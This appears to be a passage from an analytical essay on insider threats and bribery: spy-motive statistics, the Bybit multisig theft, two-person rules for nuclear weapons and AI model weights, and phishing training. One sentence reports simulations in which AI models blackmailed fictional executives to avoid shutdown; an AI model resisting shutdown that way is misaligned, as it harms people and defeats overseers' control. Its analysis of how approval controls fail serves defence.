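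The pay rise looks like poor value because it costs the company $100,000 over ten years but raises the operator's price by only $20,000, since he loses the extra pay only if someone catches him. With the better logs, the same rise adds $40,000. Good pay and good monitoring therefore make each other more effective, though monitoring that staff find insulting could reduce their loyalty. Higher pay may also make bribes less tempting by keeping employees out of debt.

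Fear of getting caught can raise the bribe an operator demands only so far. Even if he were certain to be caught, he would accept anything above $430,000, and a thief who expects to make $10 million from the archive can afford that. The company would do better to limit how much one person can deliver, so that no single bribe is worth so much. The Tesla employee who reported a $1 million offer was probably weighing more than the risk of prison. He may have had strong moral objections, or doubted that he would be paid.

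### What recent bribes bought

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-service agents to steal customer data. The agents worked for outside firms overseas, and criminals later used the data to trick customers, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). The breach affected fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly users. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom and expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on repairs and refunds.

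Outsourcing can make this kind of bribery easier, because an agent at another firm may feel little loyalty to Coinbase and his employer doesn't bear the whole loss. Customers have sued one of the vendors, TaskUs, for failing to protect their information. A New York judge dismissed parts of the case in July 2026 (Perera, 2026, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*).

A much smaller bribe led to a $100 million theft in Brazil. C&M Software connects smaller banks to Pix, the central bank's instant payment system. In March 2025 someone approached one of its junior developers in a São Paulo bar and paid him nearly $1,000 for his login, according to Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025). The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* reports that the employee, João Roque, told police he had sold his login to hackers. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for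 selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* reports that he allegedly received 5,000 reais for the login and another 10,000 for helping to develop a tool to divert money, about $2,700 in total.

Estimates of the loss differ, but even the lower one is 36,000 times the alleged bribe. OODA Loop's *Police in Brazil Arrest a Suspect Over $100M Banking Hack* reports that a single institution lost more than 540 million reais in one night, and that the authorities later froze about half of it. Bitdefender puts the total at about $140 million from six institutions.

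If Roque weighed the risks, he must have thought he was very unlikely to be caught. Even someone with no conscience, if he would lose $100,000 by getting caught, should take $2,700 only if he thinks the chance of being caught is below 2.7%. It seems more likely that Roque didn't make this calculation, or didn't know what the buyers planned. A seller who doesn't know how much the thieves expect to make can't base his price on that amount.

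A bribe that was apparently larger did much less damage at the security company CrowdStrike. In 2025 the company dismissed an employee who had shared pictures of his computer screen with hackers. Arghire's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have paid him $25,000 for data, access to the company's systems and the cookies that keep a user logged in. CrowdStrike says nobody broke into its systems. BeyondMachines' *CrowdStrike fires employee being caught sharing screenshots with Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters gang* reports that the access no longer worked by the time the hackers allegedly received the cookies, and that the hackers then publicly offered $50,000 to other CrowdStrike staff.

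If that account is right, monitoring did not deter the employee, but it made his help nearly worthless. Quick detection can therefore protect a company even from an employee who never thought about the risk of being caught.

Some insiders take a share of the proceeds instead of a fixed payment. Angelo Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs, which lock computers and demand payment, on behalf of their victims. In April 2026, he pleaded guilty over acts in 2023. Prosecutors say he told a gang about his clients' negotiating positions so that it could demand more, and took a cut (Lyngaas, 2026, *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad*). With his help, the gang obtained ransoms of $25 million or more from a nonprofit and a financial firm. He allegedly accumulated at least $10 million in assets. His employer says it knew nothing about the scheme.

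A keyholder could make the same arrangement as Martino, although Martino was not guarding a vault. Because the insider takes a share of the proceeds, the attacker needs no money in advance, and the insider earns more from a larger theft. An attacker with no budget, which might include an AI system acting on its own, could offer these terms, but the keyholder would have to believe that the share would arrive.

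### Why criminals use escrow

An insider can't sue a buyer who disappears. If he thinks the buyer will pay with probability q, a bribe of B is worth only qB to him. At q = 50%, the backup operator's price doubles from $110,000 to $220,000. The buyer also risks paying for a password that doesn't work.

Criminal marketplaces have ways to reduce both worries. The security firm Intel 471 analysed 85 records of insider dealing, including 45 recruitment attempts and 12 advertisements for services that relied on an employee's access. According to Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (2026), some criminals used or proposed staged payments, checks on the other party, or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the insider delivers. Others paid brokers to find suitable employees, and a trusted broker can make an offer more believable without increasing it.

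ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* gives prices from a similar study by the security firm TrendAI. Insiders at social media companies could get $1,000 to $7,000 for lifting an account ban. One buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. A login to a government-linked platform might cost a few hundred dollars.

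These are advertised prices, and some of the advertisers are probably swindlers. It is also hard to tell how many employees would sell. ITPro cites a report by the fraud-prevention body Cifas that one in eight Britons has sold a company login or knows someone who has. One seller may have dozens of acquaintances, so the share who have sold a login themselves could be far lower.

### What American spies wanted, and what they got

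Espionage cases provide better evidence on motives. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Coders judged each person's motives from press reports and other published sources, and picked out the strongest. The table gives totals for the whole period.

| Motive | Strongest motive | Motive of any strength |
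|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 | 136 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 52 | 65 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 27 | 59 |
| Wish to please someone | 19 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 11 |
| Recognition | 2 | 27 |
| Thrills | 2 | 25 |

Money was the strongest motive for about half of the spies, and loyalty to someone else was the strongest for a quarter. A spy who believes in the other side's cause may think spying is morally right and do it without pay. Money matters less in the recent cases, partly because Herbig's later cases include more leakers and unregistered foreign agents. Among people who began after 1989, money was the strongest motive for 25 and loyalty for 24. Grievances contributed to more than twice as many cases as those in which they were the strongest motive, which fits the idea that a grudge strengthens other motives.

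Of the 207 people whose first step is known, 120 (58%) volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and friends or relatives recruited 30. This is much better evidence than the ten spy cases, six of which involved volunteers, and it suggests that finding a willing person matters more than persuading a loyal one. More than 20 million Americans held security clearances over roughly the same period, so only about one in 100,000 became a known spy. But most of the others presumably never received an offer, so this doesn't show how many would have accepted one.

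Most spies also earned little for the risk they took. Of the 172 for whom Herbig found payment information, 94 received nothing. The authorities stopped about half of those 94 before they had passed anything on, and another quarter acted from conviction. Only 18 of the 172, including John Walker, received $100,000 or more. Yet among the spies who began after 1989, 63 of the 66 with known sentences went to prison. Spies who were never caught may have done better, but many of those who were caught clearly overestimated the money or underestimated the risk.

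Sometimes the buyer was an undercover FBI agent. Brian Orr, a former engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold one data on the network that controls American military satellites for $5,000, thinking he was dealing with a Chinese representative. He got 37 months in prison. Such operations also protect other secrets, because anyone who hears about them has reason to doubt the next buyer.

### How a skilled recruiter lowers the price

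One of Herbig's cases supports the view that a cleverer recruiter can pay less. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman, collected information for a contact who worked for the Chinese government. He befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped for a well-paid consulting job after he retired. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and covered his gambling. He told Bergersen that the information would go to Taiwan, which presumably made the betrayal seem smaller. A hidden camera later filmed Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out, and Kuo assuring him that Kuo would only take notes.

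Kuo worked on every part of the inequality. His story about Taiwan eased Bergersen's moral reluctance, his reassurance reduced the risk Bergersen saw, and the prospect of a job made the reward look larger than the cash alone. An AI with the same skill might well do the same, but Kuo also relied on being a friend who could share a meal and hand over folded banknotes in a car. He knew another source, James Fondren, from their country club. Fondren wrote 30 reports over about eleven years for $800 to $1,500 each, so all 30 cost at most $45,000.

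### Why threats may suit thieves better than spies

A threatened keyholder weighs the harm he expects from refusing against pL + M. If a stranger threatens a technician's children, that harm is greater than any penalty an employer could impose. Coercion should therefore be very effective, but it played a part in only 11 of Herbig's 209 cases and was the strongest motive in five, all of which began before 1980.

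Few spies are coerced, probably because spying takes time. A coerced spy has a strong motive to go to the authorities, and his handler has to keep him frightened for months or years. A paid spy shares the guilt, which gives him his own reason to stay quiet. But a thief needs a keyholder's help for only one night, as in the Northern Bank kidnappings, so the low figure for spies shouldn't reassure a bank.

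### Elections where a briber can't check what he bought

A bribe is a bad investment if the briber can't tell whether he got what he paid for. The secret ballot protects elections this way, because a voter can take the money and vote as she likes. Online voting weakens that protection, since a buyer can watch her vote or demand her login. In their 2005 paper *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed a way to restore it:

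1. Each voter registers in private and receives a credential, which is a long random string. The authorities publish an encrypted list of the valid credentials.
2. To vote, she sends her choice and her credential, both encrypted, through an anonymous channel.
3. If someone tries to buy or force her vote, she gives him a made-up credential. He can't distinguish it from a real one, and the system accepts ballots that use it without any warning.
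4. When she is alone, she votes with her real credential.
5. The authorities shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots so that nobody can trace them. They compare each credential with the list without decrypting either, discard the ballots with false credentials, and count the rest.

The buyer can see that the authorities discarded some ballots, but not whether his was among them. He can't tell a voter who obeys from one who cheats him, so he has little reason to pay anyone. The same design weakens threats, because a voter can pretend to give in. It assumes that she has some time alone and registers without the coercer present, and that not all of the authorities are corrupt. The published totals can also reveal her deception in extreme cases, for example if the candidate the buyer paid for receives no votes.

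A vault can rarely deter bribery by keeping the buyer from checking what he bought. It has to open for whoever uses the right key, so someone who buys a recovery key from the backup operator can try it and see whether the files open. Escrow works well for the same reason, since the buyer can test a login before the third party releases the money. An election can prevent this kind of check by hiding one person's choice inside a total.

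Designers can partly imitate the false credential. Some encryption programs let a user set two passwords, one for the real files and one for a harmless set, so that she can reveal the harmless one under pressure. This works only if the attacker doesn't know what the real files should look like. It can also endanger the user, because someone who has given up everything can't prove that there isn't another password. A code that opens the door and silently calls for help is safer in this respect, since the attacker gets what he expected, but it protects the contents only if help arrives before he leaves.

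### What cheaper searching would change

AI seems more likely to make an attacker's work easier than to change what a keyholder wants. Suppose that only one of a company's twenty keyholders would take a bribe, that half of those who refuse report the offer, and that the first report ends the attack. An attacker who approaches them in random order has a 10% chance of reaching the willing one before someone reports him. If an AI narrowed the list to three people, including the willing one, his chance would rise to 58%. Sending offers more cheaply wouldn't help him, because the reports are what stop him.

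Cheaper approaches would help an anonymous attacker abroad who will settle for an insider at any company and doesn't much mind being reported. If one employee in a thousand accepts and each approach costs $20 of a recruiter's time, he spends $20,000 to find one insider. At ten cents an approach, he spends $100, and the bribe becomes his main expense. Companies whose low-paid staff have valuable access would probably suffer most.

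How well an AI could pick out a willing seller is much less certain. In the phishing experiment by Heiding et al., an AI researched most of its targets accurately, but knowing where someone works doesn't reveal whether he would betray his employer. Some people do complain online about their bosses or their debts. An employer could look for the same signs and offer help before anyone tries to recruit them, though staff might resent the surveillance.

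Some criminals avoid the need for bribery by getting hired themselves. PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks’ Newest Insider Threat* (2026) describes how they use stolen identities and AI-generated credentials to get jobs, then enter company systems through genuine accounts. The person behind a false identity feels no loyalty to the company and loses little if it dismisses him, so good pay and the threat of dismissal won't deter him. Meeting new staff in person and limiting their early access should work better.

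Evidence of AI systems coercing anyone comes mainly from simulations. In simulated offices, models from several developers have blackmailed fictional executives to avoid being shut down, but no real person had to decide whether to give in. In the C&M case, by contrast, a person reportedly made the first approach face to face and paid a real employee.

Police could also use AI systems, at little cost, to pose as buyers on the forums where insiders advertise. Each arrest would make other sellers less sure that a buyer was genuine. This would probably do less to protect someone like the C&M employee, who reportedly got his offer in a bar.

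## What two-person rules achieve

The developer in the C&M case allegedly sold thieves a login they could use without help from anyone else in the company. A two-person rule would make such a login useless on its own, because two authorised people must approve an act before it can go through. Banks call this the four-eyes principle. It differs from separation of duty, in which people do different parts of one job. How much protection the second person adds depends mostly on whether the same thing would sway both people.

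### The procedure around nuclear weapons

The US military applies the rule most strictly to nuclear weapons. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong step in the task. Someone with a security clearance but no knowledge of the task wouldn't qualify, because they couldn't tell a repair from sabotage.

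The US Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020), an instruction for its nuclear units, sets out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A commander authorises each member of the pair, who must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and know the requirements of the task.
2. The pair works in a "no-lone zone", an area where nobody may have a chance to tamper with a weapon or critical part alone.
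3. If either sees the other do something wrong or unauthorised, he must stop it immediately.
4. They keep watching each other until another authorised team relieves them or they have secured the weapon.
5. Anyone who finds that a lone person had an opportunity to tamper must report it, whether or not he used it.

Other rules prevent teams from meeting the two-person requirement in name only. Two people with interim certification can't form a team, and the guard who controls the entrance can't count as a partner for someone inside. An unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts. During some maintenance work at launch centres, two combination locks secure a door and nobody may know both combinations. In one version, the maintenance team also seals the door and checks the seal's serial number with someone off site, so the people at the door can't replace the seal unnoticed.

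Equipment can also enforce the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. That distance still prevents one person from turning both keys when a tired crew ignores the regulation.

The procedure has exceptions for emergencies, and team members may briefly lose sight of each other if the task makes this unavoidable. The Department of Defense says its safety measures give acceptable but not absolute assurance. It also tells units to use as few people as the work allows, because everyone near a weapon is another potential insider.

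### What a second approver is worth on paper

If an attacker has a probability p of turning an approver in one attempt, whether by trickery, bribery or any other means, then the probability of turning two independent approvers with one attempt on each is p². When p is 5%, that is 0.25%.

Two colleagues are rarely independent. They may have the same boss and the same training, and a forged order that looks genuine to one will probably look genuine to the other. If r is the correlation between their decisions, the chance of turning both is

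p² + r·p(1 − p).

The added term is the covariance, which measures how much more often both approvers give in than they would if their decisions were independent. With r = 0.3, the risk is 1.7%, almost seven times the figure for independent approvers. Once the first approver has given in, the chance that the second does too is about 34% instead of 5%. With r = 1, the risk is 5%, the same as with a single approver.

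An attacker may be able to try again until someone reports him. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that someone reports a failed one. By the same reasoning as with the twenty keyholders, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is

q / (q + (1 − q)d).

The table uses p = 5% and assumes that one failed attempt in five leads to a report.

| Approval needed from | Success in one attempt | Eventual success |
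|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 21% |
| Two independent people | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| Two people with a correlation of 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.8% |

Even a correlated second approver removes more than half of the long-run risk. But the result depends heavily on reporting. If each of two independent approvers has a 20% chance of reporting an approach he refuses, the attacker's eventual chance of success falls to about 0.7%. That chance rises to 4.8% if each approver leaves reporting to the other and only 5% of failed attempts get reported.

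The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That chance could rise if the attacker learns from a refusal, or fall if the approver becomes more suspicious after refusing an odd request.

### Sharing a key among seven people

If an archive needs two particular people to open it, it stays shut whenever either is ill. Organisations therefore often use k-of-n approval, in which any k of n keyholders can authorise an action together.

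Cryptography can enforce a two-person rule. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that any k keyholders can rebuild it. When k is 2, the secret is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each keyholder gets one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the secret, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so one point reveals nothing about the secret. For a larger k, the line becomes a curve that takes more points to fix.

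Extra keyholders make an archive easier to open for everyone, including an attacker. The next table assumes that the attacker approaches every keyholder and nobody reports him. It also assumes that each keyholder has an independent 5% chance of giving in and is unavailable 10% of the time.

| Rule | Attacker turns enough keyholders | Too few keyholders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
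| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | Less than 0.001% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.3% |

A company that lets any 2 of 7 keyholders approve access loses almost all the benefit of the second person, because an attacker can succeed with any of 21 pairs. Requiring a third approver restores most of that benefit and still leaves the archive almost always available. So an organisation that adds spare keyholders should usually raise the number of required approvals too.

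Reporting also helps here, because any of the seven people an attacker approaches might report him. If each person who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting him, and any report arrives in time to stop him, his chance of success under the 2-of-7 rule drops from 4.4% to about 1.5%.

### When pairs take more bribes than individuals

Laboratory experiments suggest that two people deciding together can talk each other into taking a bribe, so a second approver may not be the extra obstacle assumed in the arithmetic. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) compared single officials with pairs in a game with 192 participants in Munich.

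In each of ten rounds, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official then decided whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders, who were either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. Participants kept the same partners throughout and earned about €14 on average.

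When two officials decided together, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, they voted again, and after a second disagreement they had a minute to exchange messages. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice stood, so either of them could block the deal.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Two independent officials with the same tendencies would have done so about 6% of the time. Pairs actually did so 47% of the time when each official received a full bribe, and 42% when they split one. Correlation between the officials can't explain this, because the formula gives at most 25% even with r = 1. Deciding together must have made the officials more willing to take part.

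Most of the harm seems to have come after the first vote. Schikora's figures imply that both officials initially voted for the favour in 22–24% of cases, close to the rate for single officials, and that their first votes had a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. But when they disagreed at first, the deal still went through in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with a shared one, even though the official who wanted to refuse could have vetoed it.

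Only about one statement in eight in the officials' messages mentioned the harm to others, and in most of those conversations someone then argued for keeping the briber happy. Pairs also bargained better than individuals, as they tended to refuse small bribes and reward large ones, which encouraged the briber to pay more.

A designer could respond by collecting the two approvals separately and treating the first refusal as final. This seems sensible, but Schikora didn't test it, and people may vote differently when they know there will be no discussion. Ruling out discussion would also prevent an honest approver from talking a colleague out of a mistake.

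The game had no police or employer, so an honest official could block a deal but couldn't report her partner for suggesting it. The risk of being reported is a corrupt employee's strongest reason to fear a second approver. In a bank, an employee who proposes a theft to a colleague risks prison before he has stolen anything. The experiment is good evidence that vetoes are weaker than they look when people discuss a profitable offer in private, but much poorer evidence of how often a vault manager would join a theft.

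Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether groups are more corrupt than individuals. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found more corruption in three-person groups than among individuals in both China and Germany, among both the bribers and the bribed. German women were the exception and behaved more honestly in groups. The Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) dataset, *Converted data*, covers 504 students.

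In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) instead required two people to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Repetition evidently doesn't always have the same effect, because Schikora's pairs also played repeatedly and became very good at cooperating with the briber.

Partners may behave worse partly because each feels less responsible. In Verbel's *Easier Together* (2024), a participant acting as an official could reach the same corrupt result by embezzling money alone or by accepting a bribe that another participant had offered. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption when it took two people. In the bribery inequality, sharing the decision would then lower the moral cost M for each person. Verbel studied a briber and an official rather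 than two approvers, so the result supports this explanation only indirectly.

In another experiment, a two-official rule did reduce corruption by making bribers less certain of the outcome, but the benefit disappeared when a middleman knew the lowest bribe that officials would accept. An AI system that could estimate what each approver wants might fill the same role, although it would have to infer this about real people, whereas the experimenters gave the middleman the information.

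### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals provide evidence from people doing their real jobs. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. A check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?"

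In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Australia. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1%) got an independent check, while 92.5% got a primed check and the rest got an incomplete check or none. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

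The required double-checks may still have prevented some errors. Few of the doses that needed a check went without one, so the comparison was imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Those nurses may have been more careful anyway, but they probably also wanted to hear the second opinion they had asked for.

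A randomised simulation reported by Amy Douglass and colleagues in 2018 gave better results. In it, 9% of nurses working with a single check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33% of those using a double-check. If two independent checkers each had a 9% chance of noticing, at least one would do so 17% of the time. The double-checkers did better than that, but the experiment had only 43 pairs and the difference could be due to chance.

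A second person can catch errors that the first one misses, but the hospital observations suggest that under ordinary working conditions the second person quickly comes to just agree with the first one's judgement. The company's department head might do something similar if a colleague sends her an access request with the message "I've checked this one". Nobody at the hospital was trying to deceive the nurses, whereas an attacker would choose a mistake that both people are likely to miss.

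### Why more people can mean less security

Scott Sagan's 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. The guards may all share one weakness, or each may relax because he expects the others to be alert. Managers who feel safer may take risks that cancel out the benefit. Any new guard could also be an insider.

A second person makes an act harder only if the act requires both people. If either can do it alone, adding a person increases the risk. Two keyholders who each have an independent 5% chance of giving in create a nearly 10% chance that at least one will. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) describes how extra security staff were sent to Indira Gandhi's residence after death threats in 1984. Two of her own guards shot her that October. Each had a weapon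 and could use it without anyone's approval.

Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders won't work together. Nuclear security experts in one survey generally thought that a single insider was a credible threat but that a conspiracy was not. Yet in a Sandia National Laboratories study of major heists, conspiracies of insiders outnumbered insiders acting alone. The study can't show how easily people form conspiracies, because it includes only major heists, and a well-guarded target may be impossible to rob alone. It does show that serious thieves have overcome the problem of a second keyholder many times.

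Threats can also work on two people, as a well-organised gang showed in the Northern Bank kidnappings, although threatening two families takes more men and gives more people a chance to raise the alarm.

Sagan's worry about shared weaknesses applies even to people under the strictest two-person rules. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly tests about the missile launch system. These officers served underground in pairs, and each was supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Soon 92 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base, were suspected of cheating or of knowing about it and saying nothing. Some had texted the answers to colleagues. Investigators learned of the cheating while looking into an unrelated drug case.

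In the cheating scandal, dozens of carefully screened officers with a clear duty to report problems saw colleagues break the rules and kept quiet. They had the same reason to keep quiet, because commanders treated near-perfect scores as necessary for promotion. For this kind of misconduct, d was apparently close to zero, and adding a third officer from the same base to each crew would hardly have raised it. Copying test answers is far less serious than helping to launch a missile, however, and the scandal provides no evidence that officers would have helped with a launch.

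### One false screen, several signatures

A common-cause failure happens when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. One such failure cost the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit about $1.5 billion in February 2025, in what was then the largest recorded cryptocurrency theft.

Bybit kept much of its money in a wallet that required signatures from several people. Each signer had a separate key on a separate device, so a thief who stole one key could do nothing with it. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers, who never had to steal any of the keys. According to the investigations that followed, the theft worked like this:

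1. The hackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software.
2. They used his access to change the web page on which customers prepared transactions. The altered code activated only for particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers saw nothing unusual.
3. On 21 February, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer to another of the exchange's own wallets. The page showed the transfer they expected.
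4. The page sent their signing devices a different transaction, which replaced the program that controlled the wallet.
5. The signers approved it one after another. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last.
6. The hackers now controlled the wallet and emptied it. Within minutes they had put a clean copy of the code back on Safe's website.

The signatures were genuine, and the cryptography worked as designed. Each signer used a different key, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing. Their devices received the real transaction but didn't make its effect obvious. Each later signer who checked the page was in practice repeating the previous signer's check.

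A simple extension of the arithmetic shows why more signatures wouldn't have helped. Suppose that a common cause has probability c of fooling everyone at once, and that otherwise each of k approvers gives in independently with probability p. The attacker's chance is then

c + (1 − c)p^k.

If c is 1% and p is 5%, two approvers leave a risk of about 1.2%, three leave 1.01% and ten leave 1.00%. Once there are two or three approvers, the organisation should focus on reducing c. Bybit's signers could have done this by having one person decode the transaction on a separate computer, with software from another supplier, and compare it with what the signing device was about to approve. A delay before any change to the program controlling the wallet would also have given them time to notice the change.

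The developer at Safe mattered most to the attack, although he couldn't sign anything. By compromising him, the hackers reached several careful signers without having to speak to them.

An attacker who gets better at deception would probably aim for failures like this, because one convincing forgery takes less effort than several separate manipulations. Two-person rules may therefore protect less against a very capable attacker than the same arithmetic suggests they do against an ordinary thief, since the capable attacker can look for whatever makes r high.

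### Who has adopted the rule

The National Security Agency adopted a two-person rule only after Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a systems administrator, copied a huge number of its secret files in 2013 and gave many to journalists. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* reports that the agency had at least 1,000 systems administrators at the time, and that its director, Keith Alexander, promised a two-man rule for access to sensitive material.

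If any two of 1,000 administrators can approve an act, there are 499,500 possible pairs. A dishonest administrator needs only one willing colleague, and he can choose the person he knows best. A smaller group gives him less choice. Route Fifty reports that the technology company Unisys found it had more than 100 Microsoft administrators and cut the number to fewer than 15, which reduced the possible pairs from about 5,000 to at most 91. The system could also pick the second approver at random, so that a dishonest administrator's request would usually go to an honest one.

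The NSA announced the rule but struggled to carry it out. In a 2016 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had introduced two-person controls at its data centres and machine rooms but did not consistently lock the server racks inside. Nor had it effectively reduced the number of people with special access. The agency couldn't show how many it had started with, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency still hadn't properly implemented two-person access at data centres and equipment rooms.

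These audits measured whether the NSA followed its rule, not whether the rule stopped any thefts. They are still a reason for caution about p², which applies only to acts that actually need two people. If one entry in ten goes through with a single approver, an attacker who can tell which entries those are will use one of them.

American nuclear regulators spent years arguing over whether to require the two-person rule. The Department of Energy has used it at its own sites for decades. In 2011, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees private nuclear companies, proposed requiring two qualified people to be present whenever anyone handled or counted sensitive nuclear material. According to *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (Lyman, 2013), the staff estimated the cost at $165,000 for the three most sensitive plants together and about $550,000 for eight others.

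The industry objected to the rule's likely impact, and two commissioners doubted it was worth having. In 2013 the commission told its staff to do a formal cost-benefit analysis first, and the staff postponed the proposal to avoid delaying other changes. Lyman, a critic of the commission at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the benefit of preventing the theft of bomb material is obvious and that nobody can sensibly put a figure on it.

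He is a little too confident about that, because a second person often adds less than expected. But the Luch case supports him. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium there while his colleagues were out of the room, and a working two-person rule would have removed that opportunity. At an average of $55,000 for each of the three most sensitive plants, the rule wouldn't need to prevent many thefts to be worthwhile.

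AI companies have begun to apply the two-person rule to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its new security measures. OpenAI had written in 2024 that some sensitive access to its research systems needed approval from more than one person.

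The evidence available in 2026 is mostly the companies' own descriptions, which contain little information about how often approvers refuse requests or whether outsiders have tested the controls. Anthropic said in 2025 that its new security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders who already had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. The company adopted a two-party rule without claiming to have solved the insider problem, which seems an accurate view of what such a rule can do.

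Weights are harder to guard than a weapon in a storage vault, because the developer's computers have to read them constantly to answer customers. A rule that covers only people who ask to copy the weights leaves out engineers who can change the programs that read them. Those changes also need a second approver who understands the code. If one AI system writes a change and a copy of the same system reviews it, the copy may miss the same problems. A human reviewer who relies on that system's summary is in much the same position as Bybit's signers, who approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

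### Where a second person helps most

A second approver is most valuable for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as releasing a recovery key or replacing the program that controls a wallet. People have time to check a request that arrives twice a year. If a department head gets forty requests a morning, the company would do better to require fewer approvals and check each one more carefully.

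The company with the encrypted archive could set up its recovery key like this:

1. It divides the key among five people in different departments, any three of whom can rebuild it.
2. The system chooses the three approvers, so the person making the request can't pick his friends.
3. Each approver finds out separately why someone needs the key. One rings the person who made the request on a known number, another asks his manager, and the third checks that the normal login really has failed.
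4. They answer separately, and a single refusal stops the request until a security officer has looked into it.
5. The company waits a day before releasing the key and tells all five people that a request is under way.

If each of the five approvers has an independent 5% chance of giving in, the chance that three particular ones all do is about 1 in 8,000. The true risk would be higher, mainly because a convincing false emergency or a compromised computer on which they rebuild the key could affect all three at once. The separate checks in the third step are meant to reduce this shared risk, and they probably matter more than the number of approvers.

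The arrangement works best against an attacker who has bribed one approver or threatened his family, because the attacker still lacks the other two shares. It is weaker against a false story that can pass three different checks, and weakest against a sincere argument that would persuade most of the staff. If the company really were hiding a danger to the public, three approvers might all reach the same conclusion for the same reasons.

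The security officer must also be unable to release the key alone, or the attacker will target her. The system counts logins rather than people, so if a busy approver lends a colleague his password to avoid delaying work, the colleague can give both approvals and the system will record that two people agreed.

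## Credentials that their holders cannot give away

A password is information, so an approver who can lend it to a colleague can also read it out to a stranger on the telephone. Engineers prefer credentials that the holder can't read out, because an AI system's skill at persuasion then matters much less. Those who think attackers will go through human operators expect them to persuade whoever replaces lost credentials instead. The evidence suggests that these credentials do protect logins, but that attackers can still exploit the process for replacing lost keys.

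### What phishing training achieved at a hospital group

Most organisations try to teach people to recognise tricks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analyses a trial of this approach on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the employees received simulated phishing emails about subjects such as a shared document, a traffic ticket or a new holiday policy.

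The hospital group randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either a list of tips or an interactive exercise. Some versions gave general advice, and others explained the email that had fooled the employee. In the fifth group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those in the fifth group. The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least effective of the ten emails, compared with 30.8% for the one about holidays. Over the whole trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The yearly security course required of all staff made no detectable difference, however recently they had taken it.

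If each of the archive's twenty keyholders had an independent 30.8% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click would be 99.9%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points would still leave the overall chance at 99.9%. These figures overstate the danger of a single email, because a click does less harm than a surrendered password, but a small improvement in each person helps little when one mistake is enough.

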